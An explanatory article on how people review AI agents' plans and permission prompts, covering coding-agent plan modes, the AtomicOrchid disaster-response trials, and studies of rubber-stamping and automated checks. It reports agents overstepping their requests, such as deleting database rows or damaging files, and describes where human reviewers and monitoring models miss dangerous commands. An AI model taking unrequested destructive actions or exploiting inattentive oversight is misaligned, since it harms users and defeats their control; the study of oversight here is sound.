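# Human approval of AI agents' plans: approving without checking, and being overloaded with detail

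## What is a person approving when an agent presents a plan?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and people usually state the goal as a request in ordinary language, such as "book this trip" or "move these records to the new database". An agent that misunderstands a request may delete files, send messages, or spend hours building the wrong thing, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad answer.

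Plan approval is a common safeguard against this. The agent proposes a plan, which is a set of steps, assignments or changes, and may not start until a person accepts it. The person who approves, edits or rejects the plan is the reviewer. Researchers who study vehicles and control rooms, where people approved machines' proposals decades before language models existed, call this person the operator.

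Asking a person to approve a plan is most familiar from programming. Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, have a "plan mode", so a coding request is the easiest place to see what the reviewer is agreeing to.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers change the email address on their account. She opens Claude Code, presses Shift and Tab until the screen shows plan mode, and types her request. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent then reads files and runs commands to explore the code but does not edit it. Claude Code blocks edits until she approves a plan, unless she started the session with the option to bypass permission checks. The agent might find the page where customers see their details, the database table that stores their email addresses, and the code that sends emails. Some tools,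 such as Cursor in its *Plan Mode*, also ask the developer clarifying questions at this stage.

Then the agent writes the plan. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's version in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) and found that it is an ordinary text file with no further structure. The shop's plan might have a dozen lines: add a form to the account page, check that nobody else uses the new address, update the customer table, send a confirmation message, write tests. Ronacher also published parts of the instructions that Claude Code gives the model when planning begins. They require the model to include only the approach it recommends, name the critical files, and keep the plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively".

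A plan has two readers, the agent and the developer. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review plans and of a tool to help them, describes the plan as both a detailed prompt for the agent and the developer's chance to check what the agent has understood. Details that the agent needs can hide the few lines that the developer should question.

When the plan is ready, Claude Code displays it and waits for the developer to answer. Anthropic lists three main answers. "No, keep planning" sends the agent back with the developer's comments. The other two accept the plan, and the agent starts to edit. With one, the developer reviews each edit as it comes. With the other, "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's actions in her place. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it before she answers. She can approve the plan just by pressing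 Shift+Tab while the question is on the screen, though at other times the same keys leave plan mode.

The user has approved the agent's own description of the work it intends to do. No code exists yet, so she has not approved any. The plan describes one approach without mentioning alternatives. The same keystroke also sets how closely she will watch the agent carry it out.

Now suppose that the shop files its invoices under the customer's email address, in a part of the system that the agent never opened. The plan doesn't mention invoices, and every line looks reasonable, but any customer who changes their email address will no longer see their old invoices. One of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a similar problem, in which a plan relied on a connection that the company's network did not allow. The restriction was recorded deep in another team's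 wiki.

### What each point of review can prevent

A person can check a coding agent at three points. Before the work starts, they can approve its plan. During the work, they can respond to permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action, such as running a command. Afterward, they can review the finished changes. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to Codex, covers all three. It describes a plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, an approval setting that determines when the agent must ask before running a command, and a review of the "diff", the line-by-line record of what changed.

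Work that is heading in the wrong direction takes the least effort to stop at plan approval. If the shop's developer knows how the invoices work, she can fix the problem by adding one sentence to the plan. But she can only correct what she sees or already knows. Felder and colleagues found that their interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work, which is much harder to tell in unfamiliar code. Approval also can't prevent mistakes the agent makes when it turns a good plan into code.

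A permission prompt is better suited to stopping one dangerous act. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex prompts the user for approval before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that needs network access. The reviewer sees the command and can refuse to let the agent wipe a live database or upload customer records, but she sees very little of its purpose. Permission prompts would not have saved the shop's invoices, because adding a form and updating a table each look harmless on their own.

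Permission prompts are also becoming rarer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. But Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, where the second model makes these decisions. Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations. A developer who keeps the default settings will see few prompts and will mostly judge the plan, if she asks for one, and the finished changes.

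Only a review of finished work covers what the agent actually did. A test that changes a customer's address and then opens an old invoice would expose the shop's fault at once. But by then the work is already done. If the result is wrong, Cursor advises the developer to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. Reverting works for files but not for ten thousand emails that have already been sent. Finished work can also be too big to judge. An interviewee in Felder and colleagues' study recalled that early attempts without a plan ended in "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

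Developers rely on this last review, sometimes heavily. Another interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but went through the resulting code line by line. Five of the ten interviewees had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. That seems a sensible way to divide their effort, as long as the work is reversible and somebody does inspect it.

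### In the loop and on the loop

In discussions of human control over machines, a person is "in the loop" if nothing proceeds until that person approves it, and "on the loop" if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and may intervene. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms* gives similar definitions, in which a human in the loop makes the final decision and a human on the loop supervises a system that operates autonomously.

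Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the loop metaphor obscures more than it reveals. They ask instead whether the person's contribution is causally necessary for the system to produce its decision. If it is, the person works like a gate. If the system would produce the decision anyway and the person can only prevent or change it, the person works like a switch. As a rough test, if the work waits while the reviewer is at lunch, she is working as a gate.

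By this test, plan approval puts the reviewer in the loop. Five minutes later she may be on the loop, watching the agent work in auto mode and ready to stop it. Baum and Laux allow for such mixtures because the person's role depends on the process in question. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it.

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, so a reviewer who accepts every plan unread is as much in the loop as one who studies each for an hour. They accept this because they are describing the reviewer's causal position, not its quality. They write that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position for it to be worth anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal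 data, is concerned with the quality of oversight. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the system's decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as equivalent to an automated one and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

Two older terms from aviation and control rooms are management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, and management by exception, in which it acts unless somebody stops it. They are adjacent levels on a well-known ten-level scale of automation. In the version printed in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to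 veto before it acts.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell simulated a mission against air defences in which one person supervised four drones. In the most automated version, which corresponds roughly to level 6, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself once preset conditions were met. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a coloured box appeared that the operator could use to veto it. The equivalent for the shop would be a plan that starts to run in half a minute unless the developer objects. If the developer doesn't respond, the plan runs at level 6 but not at level 5. Baum and Laux argue that this one step on the scale gives the person a different kind of role, even though it looks like a small change to the software.

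Consent and exception correspond fairly well to "in the loop" and "on the loop". "On the loop" is the wider term because it also covers a person who watches a dashboard but has no fixed point at which to veto an action.

### How a reviewer can go wrong

A reviewer can err by approving a flawed plan, rejecting a sound one, or making a sound one worse. For example, a developer who misremembers how the invoices work may insist on an extra step that breaks something.

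The catch rate is the share of seriously flawed proposals that a reviewer stops. It proves little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but lets no work go ahead. The approval rate is not much better, because a careful reviewer and a random one can have the same rate. If ten of a hundred plans are seriously flawed, a careful reviewer might stop seven of those, wrongly reject nine sound ones, and approve the other 84. Someone who rejects sixteen plans at random also approves 84, but stops only one or two of the flawed ones on average.

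Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it enough to notice a serious flaw. A reviewer can rubber-stamp a good plan, and if the agent is competent, most rubber-stamped plans will be good. Six of the ten practitioners in Felder and colleagues' study described skimming plans, limiting the time they gave them, or simply passing through the review. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" when the agent repeatedly asked for confirmation.

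Overload occurs when the amount or pace of material to review exceeds what the reviewer can judge well. Measures meant to prevent rubber-stamping can cause it. Suppose the shop's customers lose their invoices, and the team responds by requiring every plan to list each file it touches and each assumption it rests on. The next plan is nine pages long, and a sentence on page six wrongly assumes that no other part of the system uses the customer's phone number. The plan discloses the assumption, as the team required, but the developer still has only ten minutes to review it. One person whom Felder and colleagues interviewed would read at most a page before accepting. If the developer tries to read all nine pages in ten minutes, she is likely to miss the sentence, and if she gives up and accepts the plan, she is rubber-stamping again.

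Cummings and Mitchell described a similar trade-off for drone operators. Operators may lose track of the situation if too much is automated, but routine tasks under time pressure can overload their working memory if too little is.

### Bias, trust and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. The two overlap, but a biased reviewer may see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight, while a complacent reviewer has stopped looking for it. Better agents will not necessarily reduce complacency. The National Academies' *Human-AI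 Teaming* (2022) reports as a general finding that people overseeing more reliable automation are less likely to be aware of critical information.

Calibrated trust means trusting sound plans and distrusting unsound ones. A reviewer who is moderately suspicious of every plan lacks it, because her suspicion does not depend on whether the plan is sound.

Researchers often measure how heavy a task feels with the NASA-TLX, or Task Load Index, a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. A high score is a warning sign of overload, but it doesn't show that the reviewer judged badly. A reviewer who approves plans without checking them can have a low score, because that takes hardly any effort.

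Some plans include staff assignments as well as changes to files. An agent that schedules a hospital ward or a warehouse may propose new assignments every time conditions change, and accepting them can break up existing work pairs or groups, which is called team reformation. A reviewer who sees only the new list of names may not notice how many pairs it splits, since that requires comparing it with the old one.

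## What happens to a team when its plans are approved too quickly?

A reviewer who approves a new staff list decides for everyone on it, and most of those people never see the approval screen. In field trials published between 2014 and 2017, researchers mainly from the universities of Nottingham and Southampton studied both the people who make such decisions and the people affected by them. A planning agent sent pairs of volunteers around a university campus, at first without anyone's approval and later only after a coordinator had accepted its plan. One researcher filmed the control room while four others followed the volunteers with camcorders. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) compared the two arrangements.

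This is early work. The agent was an optimisation program, not a language model, and its plans listed names and target numbers without explanation. But in the later sessions, the coordinator's job was to approve plans.

### The disaster game

In the researchers' game, AtomicOrchid, eight volunteers play emergency responders after an imaginary explosion releases a cloud of radioactive gas. The cloud spreads over an area 400 metres square that contains a lake, roads and buildings. The players have 30 minutes to carry targets, which exist only on their phones, to a drop-off zone before the cloud covers the area. Players who stay too long in or near the cloud lose health and can "die".

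Each player is a medic, a soldier, a firefighter or a transporter, and rescuing each kind of target takes a particular pair of roles. Fuel, for example, needs a soldier and a transporter. The researchers chose this rule so that players would have to keep switching partners, which they probably do more often in the game than people do in most real jobs.

Coordinators in a nearby control room, the headquarters, can see the cloud on a map, but the players outside see only a radiation reading for the spot where they stand. The players know who is next to them, who is tired and what they have already started, most of which the coordinators have to guess.

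The planning agent works from the positions of players and targets, the players' health and a forecast of the cloud. It treats the game as a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states (who is where, which targets remain), the joint actions that the players could take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for progress. The agent searches for a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that rescues the most targets with the least walking. There are too many states to search them all, so the result is an approximation. The players receive only a partner, a target and a place to take it.

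In computer simulations reported by Jiang, Fischer and colleagues in *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (2014), the planner completed 71% of the tasks and lost no responders. A greedy algorithm, which takes whatever looks best at each step, completed 41% and lost all of them. The planner seems to have helped real players too. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (2016), report that players rescued 8 of 16 targets in one session without the agent, and 12 and 11 in two sessions with it. In the session without the agent, headquarters sent 43 task instructions, only two of which led to a rescue, and the coordinators said afterwards that the number of things they had to consider had overloaded them.

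### Assignments that nobody approved

The two sessions with the agent made up the "on-the-loop" trial. Assignments went straight to the players' phones, and each player could accept or reject them. At headquarters, a colleague of the researchers watched the assignments appear and could send text messages. The planner recalculated whenever a pair delivered a target or a player rejected an assignment.

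It sent 51 assignments. Both players accepted 24 of them, players rejected 11, and in the other 16 one or both players never answered. Because people running across a campus don't always press buttons, Jiang and colleagues also used the recordings to work out what the players did. They counted 30 assignments as followed, and the rate depended heavily on how the assignment would affect existing pairs.

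| What the assignment required | Sent | Followed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair takes a new target | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Players change partners after finishing a task | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Players drop a task they have already started | 18 | 4 | 22% |

These numbers are small, and one more refusal among the ten changes of partner would have lowered that rate to 40%. Most of the interruptions also required a change of partner, so the 22% reflects both kinds of disruption.

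Distance also mattered. In 17 cases the new partner was out of sight, and players followed only one of those assignments. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, the proposed partners were 12 metres apart on average in accepted assignments and 86 metres apart in rejected ones. Players may therefore have rejected some assignments to avoid the walk rather than out of loyalty to their current partners.

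### The social cost of a new partner

The recordings show what went wrong more clearly than the percentages do. One player, LT, was standing at a drop-off zone with three others when she received an assignment to join NK at target 16. Less than half a minute later, a new assignment paired her with NW for target 15. Neither NK nor NW was in the group at the drop-off zone. LT turned down an offer to go somewhere else with a player beside her, then walked back and forth without leaving the group. She set off only when that player pointed out that NW was looking for her. When she found NW two minutes later, the planner had already given NW another task.

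AW received five assignments in two minutes. The first sent him to target 44 with HB. They had barely started when headquarters sent a message that 44 was out of reach. Four seconds later, the planner assigned AW to 44 again with a new partner, KD. Within a minute it switched him back to HB. KD suggested that they "just decline and carry on", and both pressed reject.

But the planner treated a rejection as a constraint, not as an instruction to carry on, and kept the player who had rejected a target away from it for about a minute. AW had apparently ruled himself out of the target that he and KD were walking to. He then received two more assignments, each with another partner, and went to join the second partner. KD, who now had no task, argued briefly and then followed him.

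Jiang and colleagues call this the social cost of team reformation, meaning the time and effort people spend leaving one partner without being rude, finding the next one, arguing about whether to go and abandoning work they have begun. The planner's calculations included walking distance but none of this. Pairs tended to separate without fuss when both members received new assignments at the same moment, but they disagreed and were delayed when only one did, as with AW and KD.

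Rejections could disrupt players who had no say in them, because the planner then recalculated for all eight players. Two people who refused to separate could send a stranger on the other side of the lake to a different target with a different partner. Rejections led to about a quarter of recalculations (6 of 25 according to Jiang and colleagues, and 8 of 32 according to Ramchurn and colleagues, who counted differently). Rejecting usually worked for the pair who did it, since the next plan fitted their existing team in 9 of the 11 cases. They didn't contact the teammates they had turned down, and their phones didn't show them how the rejection had affected other players. Each recalculation could also interrupt more people, and interruptions were what players rejected most.

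The coordinator could do little about this. Headquarters sent 16 messages about who should do what, and players acted on five of them. This makes the trial a weak example of a person on the loop. The coordinator's chat messages competed with the machine's instructions, while the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation could press a button to stop the machine.

### A coordinator with an approve button

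Fischer and colleagues then rebuilt the game so that no assignment reached the players until headquarters had approved it. They also added a second coordinator. HQ2 watched the general map as before, while HQ1 had a new screen with a map beside two columns, for pending and approved assignments. HQ1 pressed one button to request a plan and another to approve everything still pending, and could drag other targets or players into the plan before approving it. A "keep" box next to an approved assignment prevented the planner from changing it in the next plan. Players could still press reject, but this now only sent HQ1 a request to reconsider.

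In two sessions the planner produced 45 assignments. The coordinators approved 34 of them unedited and changed 11. They sent the players 39 assignments, including five that they made themselves.

Two of the recorded episodes show what an active reviewer can do. In the first, HQ1 had sent CE and KH to target 03 and they were on their way, but they had not both pressed accept, so the planner counted them as available. When HQ1 requested a new plan, it assigned them to target 06. HQ1 was surprised ("What? Why am I getting?"), then realised that one of them had not accepted. He ticked "keep" on the old assignment, requested another plan and approved it. The correction took 24 seconds, and CE and KH continued to target 03 without knowing that the planner had nearly redirected them.

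The correction depended on a fact that was visible on the map but missing from the planner's data. A person in the loop is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, and HQ1 only had to notice that the plan contradicted something he already knew. The planner worked out a better plan as soon as he fixed the one assignment.

The other episode took place at the start of a session, while all the players stood waiting. HQ1 requested a plan, received four assignments and within a second or so called the plan "stupid". He replaced three of the four targets with ones very close to the cloud and approved the result. He explained to HQ2 only afterwards that they should fetch the distant targets first. Headquarters later had to cancel two assignments, and two players died in the game while trying to rescue a target from the cloud. Players completed only one of the three assignments he had changed.

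HQ1 spent more than half a minute reviewing that plan and rewrote most of it, but his changes made it worse. His strategy had some logic, because the cloud would soon have covered those targets. But the planner had used its forecast of the cloud and the players' walking times to make the assignments he discarded, and the screen didn't show him that. The software did check that every pair had the right roles for its target, and his plan passed. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could comment on a coordinator's changes or simulate their likely results.

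### Plans approved without a word

Fischer and colleagues give much less evidence of careless approval than of either of these episodes. In their discussion section, they write that headquarters sometimes "appeared" to approve the agent's assignments quickly and without discussing them aloud. Because nobody made the kind of correction that saved CE and KH's task, players had to change partners unnecessarily. The researchers attribute this to complacency, but they do not say how many such cases there were or print a transcript of one.

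We can't calculate a catch rate from this, because the 34 unedited approvals include sound plans and Fischer and colleagues do not say how many of the 45 assignments were flawed.

A quick approval with little discussion is also poor evidence that nobody checked the plan. In another of their episodes, HQ1 approved a plan two seconds after it arrived, with the words "36, yes". The two coordinators had been watching the pair in question for more than a minute, and had agreed that target 36 should come next before HQ1 requested a plan. He could approve quickly because he was checking the agent's answer against one he already had. However, the plan also contained other assignments, and the approve button accepted everything pending. The printed exchange doesn't show whether either coordinator had thought about the rest.

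Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the first trial shows why it would matter. Every assignment in the pending column is just two sets of initials and a number, so a split is easy to miss. If the coordinator misses one, he is unaffected, but the players are affected in the same ways as LT, NW and KD.

Approval by headquarters also meant that players could no longer force a new plan by pressing reject, as any of them could in the first trial. They had used this power without much thought for others, but it protected pairs from bad assignments. In the second trial HQ1 made the decision, which is an improvement if he is paying attention, because he can see all eight players and they can't. If he approves everything, a pair who object can only wait for him to notice or quietly disobey. Players rejected only one of the 39 assignments they received and left eight without a full response. There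 may have been few rejections because the coordinators filtered the plans well, or because players felt that the decision was no longer theirs.

An obvious remedy is to make the coordinator do more, but Fischer and colleagues warn that this calls for "a fine balance so as not to overburden the operator". They did not measure workload in the approval trial. In the session of the same game without a planner, however, headquarters did all the planning, the coordinators complained of overload, and players rescued half of the targets. A coordinator who examined every assignment as if there were no planner would risk similar overload.

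### Did approval make the team better?

The researchers' main measures improved. The share of assignments that both players accepted rose from 47% to 77%, and the share that ended in a rescue rose from 42% to 72%. Fischer and colleagues conclude that having a person confirm or modify each assignment led to better completion, but their figures support a weaker claim.

Some of the rise in the completion rate from 42% to 72% comes from leaving out the assignments that headquarters removed or replaced in the second trial. The first rate is 21 rescues out of all 51 assignments that the planner sent (strictly 41%). The second is 28 out of the 39 that remained after headquarters had removed or replaced those it disliked. Out of all 50 assignments that the planner and the coordinators created in the second trial, the rate is 56%, though that may be too harsh, since an assignment that a coordinator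 stopped never wasted any player's time.

The planner also lowered the first rate by changing its output. Ramchurn and colleagues counted 20 assignments that it withdrew when it recalculated, and a withdrawn assignment is unlikely to end in a rescue. Reducing this waste is worthwhile, and players surely found the second version less frustrating, but it doesn't follow that they made more rescues.

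The share of targets rescued hardly changed, from 71.8% (23 of 32) in the earlier sessions to 70% (28 of 40) in the second trial. Players rescued more targets per session in the second trial, 14 on average against 11.5, but they also had more to find, since the earlier sessions had only 16 targets each. One could argue from these figures that approval helped or that it made no difference to rescues. I would not put much weight on either argument, and the researchers don't put much on the statistics, which they describe as a supplement to their analysis of the recordings.

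Each version had only two sessions. The researchers' significance tests treat every assignment as a separate observation, although all the assignments in a session share the same players and coordinators. One unusually decisive coordinator could account for much of a difference between versions.

Other things changed along with the approval step. The new phone app drew each assignment on the map, which Fischer and colleagues think greatly reduced confusion about where to go and with whom. Headquarters had an extra person. HQ1 also decided when the planner ran, whereas before, every delivery and every rejection had triggered a new plan. Since players had refused most of the assignments that interrupted them, fewer badly timed plans would have raised acceptance even if HQ1 had approved every plan without checking it. We therefore can't tell from the trials how much of the benefit came from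 examining plans and how much came from requesting them at better times.

Even with only 51 assignments, the trials establish fairly well that it matters whether a plan splits people up. The pattern in the first trial is large and in the expected direction, and the recordings show how it came about. A coordinator with time to check only one thing about a new plan could reasonably check whether it breaks up pairs in the middle of a task.

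### A planner that expects refusals

Some of that checking could happen before anyone sees the plan. *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up to the on-the-loop trial, describes a planner that accounts for the players' likely refusals. For each possible plan, the model includes the probability that a given group of responders will reject it, and adds a fixed penalty for each rejection. A plan that looks efficient but that people will probably refuse therefore scores worse than a slightly slower one they will accept.

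The difficulty is the size of the calculation, because the planner has to track how many times each player has refused. Wu and colleagues estimate that, with eight players and up to three refusals each, this multiplies the number of states by 3⁸, or 6,561. Their algorithm first plans as if everyone will obey, then goes back through the promising plans and works out what to offer if somebody refuses. In simulations, it scored higher and took less time than a planner that started again after each rejection.

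Wu and colleagues also tested both planners with people, in one 30-minute run each with eight participants. Players rejected eight plans from the ordinary planner and none from the new one, which tended to keep existing teams together. They completed 80% of the tasks in 17 minutes with the new planner, compared with 75% in 19 minutes with the ordinary one. The researchers say these pilots are not meant to be statistically conclusive, and with one group per planner they couldn't be. The absence of rejections is the more interesting result, because the new planner was designed to avoid them. No coordinator approved plans in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would check the new planner's plans more or less carefully. A planner that rarely splits a team without good reason would leave fewer problems for a hasty reviewer to miss, though it might also give the reviewer more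 reason to stop checking.

In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend that teams of people and agents decide in advance when people should be able to intervene, and limit how much information people receive under time pressure. They also recommend that agents prompt people to question automated outputs, with as little extra mental effort as possible. They based these guidelines on earlier research and two expert workshops, not on a new trial. The guidelines address both of the dangers in AtomicOrchid, but leave open how much checking a coordinator can do before the checking itself overloads them.

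## How often do people approve agents' proposals without checking them?

The coordinators in AtomicOrchid made a few dozen decisions, and the researchers couldn't say how many of those decisions were careless. Users of coding agents get far more approval requests, and the companies that make the agents can count how many are approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

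Anthropic infers from the first figure that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects 300 at random without reading any, which on average stops only three of the dangerous ones. A second reviewer reads everything, stops all 100 dangerous proposals and also rejects 200 harmless ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of proposals, but the first has a catch rate of 3% and the second has a catch rate of 100%. A third reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99% and look like the most lenient of the three.

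An approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. If someone rejects three proposals in a hundred, and ten of the hundred are dangerous, the catch rate can't exceed 30%. But if fewer than 3% of Claude Code's prompts are dangerous, which seems likely, any catch rate is possible at that rejection rate.

### Commands that nobody sees

The approval rate also leaves out every command that Claude Code runs without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter. But Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, since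 an agent can write a Python program that deletes files. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has written a very broad one.

62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users seem to become more willing to skip checks with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent proceed without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience.

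These users decided once not to review a whole class of actions, which may be sensible on a machine with nothing valuable on it. They aren't strictly rubber-stamping, because they have no proposal to approve. Their absence affects the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts left after impatient users have switched prompts off and others have exempted routine commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often skipping review causes harm, but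 they do show that some users would have learned little from reading the prompt.

### An experiment with a planted command

The simplest way to measure how often people catch dangerous proposals is to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated check.

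The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the check allowed. Both stopped another 137 commands and allowed the remaining 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
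| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the software check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those that it blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone. Presumably the commands that the check missed often looked harmless to people too.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Growing inattention would explain this, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Some of the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

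With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less clear whether people behave this way at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. If so, their catch rate would understate how carefully they check commands that could damage their own projects. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

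The published results also don't show how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users do of all prompts, then rejecting 13.6% of the dangerous ones means they were paying some attention. If the rate was about the same for both, they weren't telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The automated check's 89% is hard to interpret for the same reason. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports separate tests in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

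Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It paid for the experiment and sells auto mode, which did better in the comparison, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. It published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default, where it also tells business customers that people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong.

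Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, found the main claim easy to believe. In his blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check allowed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of another claim in the article, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

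Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The threshold for "serious" was roughly deleting rows from a live database. This suggests that people approve such actions outside the laboratory too, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

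None of this measures how people review plans. The testers judged single commands, and nobody planted a flawed plan.

### People who stopped more

An independent experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 everyday actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60% or so.

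The two studies tested people under very different conditions. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, compared with 50 or more in the other study, and well over a third of the 18 contained something to object to. They had also just practised judging examples of the same kinds of action. Each prompt described an everyday action that a layperson could compare with the original request, whereas a shell command takes expertise to read. The catch rate clearly depends on the task, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a general measure of human attention. Still, Yan's participants approved 40% of the unwanted actions under conditions that favoured careful review.

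### What developers admit to

Surveys can show where people think they look closely, but not how often they catch bad proposals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

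Developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This second difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more prompts.

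*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

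Neither sample was random, and people may not know or admit how little they read. But their answers suggest that they check selectively rather than approve everything blindly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible strategy, since most prompts don't deserve much attention, but it works only if reviewers notice that a request is, for example, a deletion. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out.

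### Why plans draw more rejections

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, perhaps partly because they read plans more carefully. A developer may see dozens of prompts in a session but only one plan. The plan is also in ordinary language, and if she switched on plan mode herself, she has asked for something to review.

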